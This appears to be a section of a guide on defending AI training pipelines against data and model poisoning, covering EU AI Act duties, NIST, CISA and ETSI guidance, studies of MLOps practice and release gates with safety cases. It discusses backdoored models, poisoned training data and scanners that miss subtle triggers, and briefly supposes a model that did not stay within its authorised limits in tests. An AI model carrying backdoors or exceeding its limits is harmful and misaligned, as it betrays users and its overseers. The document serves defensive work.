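Withdrawing a model doesn't correct the replies it has already sent. If the company stores the model's digest with every reply, staff can list the messages that assistant-7, its compressed copy and assistant-8 wrote, search them for the false advice, and contact the customers who received it. The company also has to keep those replies out of the next ticket dataset, or it will train the poison back into the model it has just cleaned.

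## What standards and laws require and what organisations do

The support company wrote its policy to protect itself. The EU's AI Act will also require some companies to deal with poisoning, but it describes this duty only in general terms. Government agencies and standards bodies recommend more specific checks, which are voluntary. There is little evidence on how many companies run them.

### What the EU AI Act says about poisoning

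Article 15 of the Act deals with poisoning and applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or judging whether someone can have a loan. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, which cover goods such as medical devices and machinery. The support assistant is probably not high-risk while it only answers questions about orders, but the same model probably would be if the company used it to judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments.

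Paragraph 5 of *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including data poisoning and model poisoning. The article defines data poisoning as manipulating the training dataset, and model poisoning as manipulating pre-trained components used in training. False tickets in the training data would count as data poisoning, and a backdoored base model would count as model poisoning.

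Article 15 requires measures against poisoning only "where appropriate", and it doesn't mention scans, signatures or provenance records. A company could argue that a backdoor scan isn't appropriate because current scanners are unreliable. The Commission's short summary of the article omits "where appropriate", so someone who reads only the summary might think the measures are always required. The Commission warns that its summaries are not legally binding.

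It is also unclear how far the article covers insiders. An employee who changes the proportions of the training data is arguably not an "unauthorised third party", although the sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat that limit. A company that prepared only for outsiders would risk breaching the article as well as missing an insider's attack.

Paragraph 4 requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The support company's automatic retraining creates this kind of feedback loop, because accepted drafts become training examples. If the assistant were high-risk, the company would need a way to limit the effect, such as marking every reply the model wrote and capping how many enter the next dataset.

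Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Article 55 sets a separate duty for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models that can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, these providers have had to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This clearly includes keeping intruders away from the weights. It is less clear whether providers must also check their training data for poisoning, because the article doesn't mention it.

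Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in both articles and intend their analysis to help the people who write the detailed standards. General wording in the law itself does have an advantage. A law that had required spectral signatures in 2019, for example, would now be forcing companies to run a test that misses many backdoors. But it works only if somebody supplies the detail elsewhere. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy and robustness, and these are probably most needed for backdoor detection.

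### What the guidance recommends

The most detailed official guidance on secure model development is NIST's *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It adds recommendations about AI to NIST's general framework for secure software and rates the importance of each task. Companies don't have to follow it, and NIST describes it as a starting point rather than a checklist.

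Many of its recommendations match a stage of the support company's policy. The first two columns below come from NIST, and the other two show how a gate might apply each recommendation.

| Recommendation | Priority of the task | What a machine can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse data for signs of poisoning before use | High | A current report exists for this exact dataset | Whether the analysis could have found a realistic attack |
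| Track where data came from, and document any data of unknown origin | Medium | Every dataset has a record or the label "unknown" | Whether to train on data of unknown origin |
| Verify and test acquired models before use | High | The digest and signature match, and a test result exists | Whether the publisher deserves trust |
| Scan all models for malware and backdoors | High | The scanner ran on these files and raised no alarm | Whether the scan covers the behaviour that matters |
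| Restrict access to weights and the model registry | High | An account without permission can't write to the registry | Who needs access |
| Retest models after retraining or adding data sources | High | The test results name the new model's digest | Which tests are worth repeating |
| Consider safe file formats for models | Low | The files are in an approved format | Whether to allow an exception |

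NIST recommends scanning every model for backdoors but doesn't set a method or an acceptable error rate. A company could follow the recommendation with a scanner that finds only fixed trigger phrases. Its auditor would see a completed scan, even though the scanner would miss a backdoor triggered by tone or location.

The low priority for safe file formats seems odd, since a rule that accepts only safetensors weights is easy to apply and removes most of the danger of loading a model. The rating belongs to a general software task about build tools, to which NIST added the advice on model formats. In the next task, also rated low, NIST suggests recording the versions of compilers and build tools as part of a model's provenance. Liu and Tsai found this kind of detail missing from all 198 repositories of compressed models. A company that used the ratings to decide what to leave out could easily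 drop two of the more useful measures.

In other places, NIST goes further than the support company's policy. It suggests that organisations consider preventing all human access to model weights, and it recommends storing reward models, which score a model's answers during training, separately from the main model and the data. Blocking human access to the weights could be practical for the support company, because its training platform and servers can move the files without anyone opening them. But it would interfere with investigating a suspected backdoor by hand, so the company would need an isolated copy of the weights for that.

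The guidance does not cover deploying or operating AI systems. A company that follows all of it still needs its own rules for refusing unsigned models in a cluster and for replacing a withdrawn model that is already serving customers.

NIST lists the July 2024 edition as final. That edition builds on version 1.1 of the general software framework. In December 2025, NIST published a draft update of that framework with a new practice on making software updates reliable, and it planned to finish revising the framework by the end of March 2026. A company that cites the framework in its policy should therefore name the version.

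NIST is also preparing more specific material through *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025), a project to adapt its large catalogue of security controls to AI. In February 2026, NIST was still collecting comments on an outline for one of these overlays, so a finished set of controls that an auditor could use was a long way off.

In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies issued *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes when data is stored or moved, and signing each trusted revision of a dataset. It also discusses the poisoning risks that Carlini and colleagues studied, which arise from expired web addresses and the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. A gate can automate nearly all of these recommendations, though hashes can't reveal poison that was in the data before it was hashed.

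Under EN 304 223, a baseline AI security standard from the European standards body ETSI, developers are to document where public training data came from and how they obtained it, because poisoning may be discovered only after training. For example, if researchers announced that a website had served poisoned pages for a week in March, a developer with records of web addresses and download dates could check within hours whether its models were affected. The standard also recommends publishing hashes of model components so that users can check the copies they receive.

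Guidance can become binding through a contract. NIST suggests that the producer and the buyer of an AI system agree on who is responsible for each practice and how each party will attest to this. If the support company bought its assistant from a vendor, it could require the vendor to retest the model after every retraining and supply a signed result. A breach would then have legal consequences even though no law required the test.

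### Turning a legal duty into a check

A policy engine can't evaluate a sentence such as "the system shall be resilient". Someone has to translate it first. Nirujan and colleagues describe a method by Nweke and Yeng that links each legal obligation to a technical control, an automatic check and the evidence that the check produces. For the support company, the chain for Article 15 might look like this:

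1. **Obligation:** where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning.
2. **Control:** train only on ticket snapshots that have passed the data checks.
3. **Check:** compare the digest in the training request with the digests in signed, current reports on those checks.
4. **Evidence:** keep the signed result, the policy version and the decision.

The third and fourth steps are easy to automate. Most of the legal uncertainty is in the second, because a lawyer or regulator might say that the data checks were too weak for the risk, and no later step would reveal this. An auditor can still use the chain to see where the company made a judgement, and when a law changes, the company can use it to find every rule that depends on that law.

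When a language model makes the judgement instead, its verdict can change if someone rearranges the prompts and examples without changing their meaning, a finding that Nirujan and colleagues attribute to Bena and colleagues. The provider may also update the evaluator, so a model that passed in June could fail in July without having changed. A company that uses a language model in this role should fix the evaluator's version, repeat each evaluation with the material in a different order, and send inconsistent results to a person.

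It would be a mistake to choose requirements only because a machine can test them. "Every dataset has a signed record" is far easier to enforce than "the data is fit for training", so a policy can end up with many rules like the first while nobody works on the second. For high-risk uses, it would be better for the gate to require a signed judgement, with reasons, from a named person, and to check automatically that the judgement exists and refers to the right dataset. NIST similarly tells organisations to consider human approval for security checks above a risk threshold.

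### What studies of practice have measured

Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of how organisations put responsible-AI principles, such as fairness, accountability and safety, into practice in machine-learning pipelines. They found many architectures and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings or over long periods. One of the exceptions is a system that monitors medical-imaging models across several healthcare facilities for falling accuracy rather than for attacks. Clinical administrators can review cases in which a model and the radiology report disagree.

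The literature also concentrates on the later stages of the pipeline and has the least coverage of the stages where attackers poison data. If the review's counts are added up across its five themes, studies addressed model deployment 34 times, monitoring 30 times, data collection 11 times and data labelling once.

Choosing the studies involved a lot of judgement. The two reviewers' agreement on which full papers to include was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team could well have chosen a noticeably different set. The shortage of long production trials is probably real, since the search began with more than 2,500 records, but the stage counts are less certain.

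The review cites a study of open-source projects as an analysis of 53,925 repositories, but the study's analysis of actual use covers 969 projects. In *How are MLOps Frameworks Used in Open Source Projects?*, Zampetti, Stocchetti and colleagues (2026) started with 53,925 entries on GitHub's lists of projects that depend on eight popular MLOps tools. They removed tutorials, projects with fewer than 10 stars and projects not written in Python, which left 1,557 entries.

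Only 24 of the 969 projects (about 2.5%) ran one of the tools in an automatic GitHub workflow. The two most popular tools, which record the settings and results of training runs, had 447 and 400 users. Deepchecks and Evidently AI, which check data and models, had 5 and 23 users respectively. Among the projects that used pipeline-building tools, about 40 had a step that trained a model and about 10 had a step that checked data integrity.

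One of the projects uses a GitHub workflow to run a script that moves a model to the "Production" stage of its registry. This automates promotion, but the workflow is a gate only if it stops when evidence about the model is missing.

These figures probably understate what companies do. Zampetti and colleagues looked for automation only in GitHub workflows, so they would have missed checks in other delivery systems. Public projects may never reach production, and private pipelines, such as a bank's, wouldn't appear in the data. The results are better evidence of which tools developers choose to adopt. The popular tools take a few lines of code and are useful the same day, while the pipeline-building tools require developers to reorganise their work first.

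Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, examined 85 GitHub projects chosen because they already used at least one of 20 responsible-AI libraries. The developers of these projects should be more careful than average, but they did not log measures of fairness, privacy or explainability that an auditor would need, so a policy gate would have no record of those measures to check.

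The study counted 5,733 calls to the libraries, of which 89.3% concerned privacy and 2.1% fairness. Its "safety and security" category contains two libraries, Syft and TF Encrypted, which let organisations compute on data without revealing it. They do not remove poisoning from a dataset, so the category does not measure defences against it.

Foalem and colleagues also invited 2,735 contributors to a survey, and 22 replied. More than half were researchers, and people who answer a survey on responsible AI are likely to care about it more than most. The replies are useful as suggestions about what to log, but they are almost no evidence about the industry as a whole.

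None of these studies counted how many organisations check training data for poisoning or scan models for backdoors. Such checks are probably uncommon in open-source projects, since so few run even ordinary data validation automatically. Companies with security teams could be quite different. Researchers could usefully ask them which checks can block a model, how often each one did so last year, and how often someone overrode it.

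The adoption results give a practical reason to put gates in shared infrastructure. OpenSSF observes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know less about security, on average, than traditional software developers. If the support company asked each data scientist to add a signature check to every project, some would forget and others would get it wrong. If the registry and cluster ran the check for everyone, data scientists would notice it only when something failed. On the publisher's side, NVIDIA takes the same approach by signing every model it publishes, and Kaggle has experimented with signing uploads automatically.

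### Release decisions at frontier laboratories

The laboratories that build the most capable models publish system cards, which report tests of a model's abilities and behaviour, and safety frameworks, which describe precautions for dangerous capabilities. These documents are evidence about gates against poisoning only if they describe a check on training data or a search for hidden triggers. A laboratory may also publish research on a backdoor scanner without using the scanner in its own release process.

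Even a decision to stop a release may have little to do with a pipeline gate. For example, a laboratory might shelve a new model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. A model can behave this way without having been poisoned, and people also have to judge from the test results whether the behaviour is acceptable.

An automatic gate could then enforce that decision consistently, even when the people who made it were away, by using a list of withdrawn models like the support company's. People would still supply the reason for the refusal.

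Requiring a safety case before a frontier reinforcement-learning run could continue would bring the two closer together. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers in aviation, railways and other industries have long used them. Nirujan and colleagues describe one by Borg and colleagues for a car's automatic emergency brake that uses machine learning. Part of its argument is that the system detects images unlike those it was designed for and stops unreliable predictions from directly controlling the car. A reviewer can check the detector's test results separately from the rest of the argument.

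The platform could block a long training run from continuing past a certain checkpoint until it has a safety case for that checkpoint, signed by the required reviewers and based on current tests. These conditions are as easy to check automatically as those for a provenance record. The reviewers decide whether the safety case is convincing, and they should not be the people under pressure to finish the run.

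The approval would also need an expiry rule, because reinforcement learning keeps changing the model. Nirujan and colleagues describe designs for railways and aviation in which monitoring can trigger a new safety evaluation when conditions change. A training platform could do the same if the model started to behave differently or somebody edited the grading code. To cover poisoning, the safety case would need a claim such as "no outsider could have altered the training tasks", and evidence that reviewers could check. Otherwise, a run could have an excellent safety case for its known dangers and still be training on tasks that an attacker had changed.
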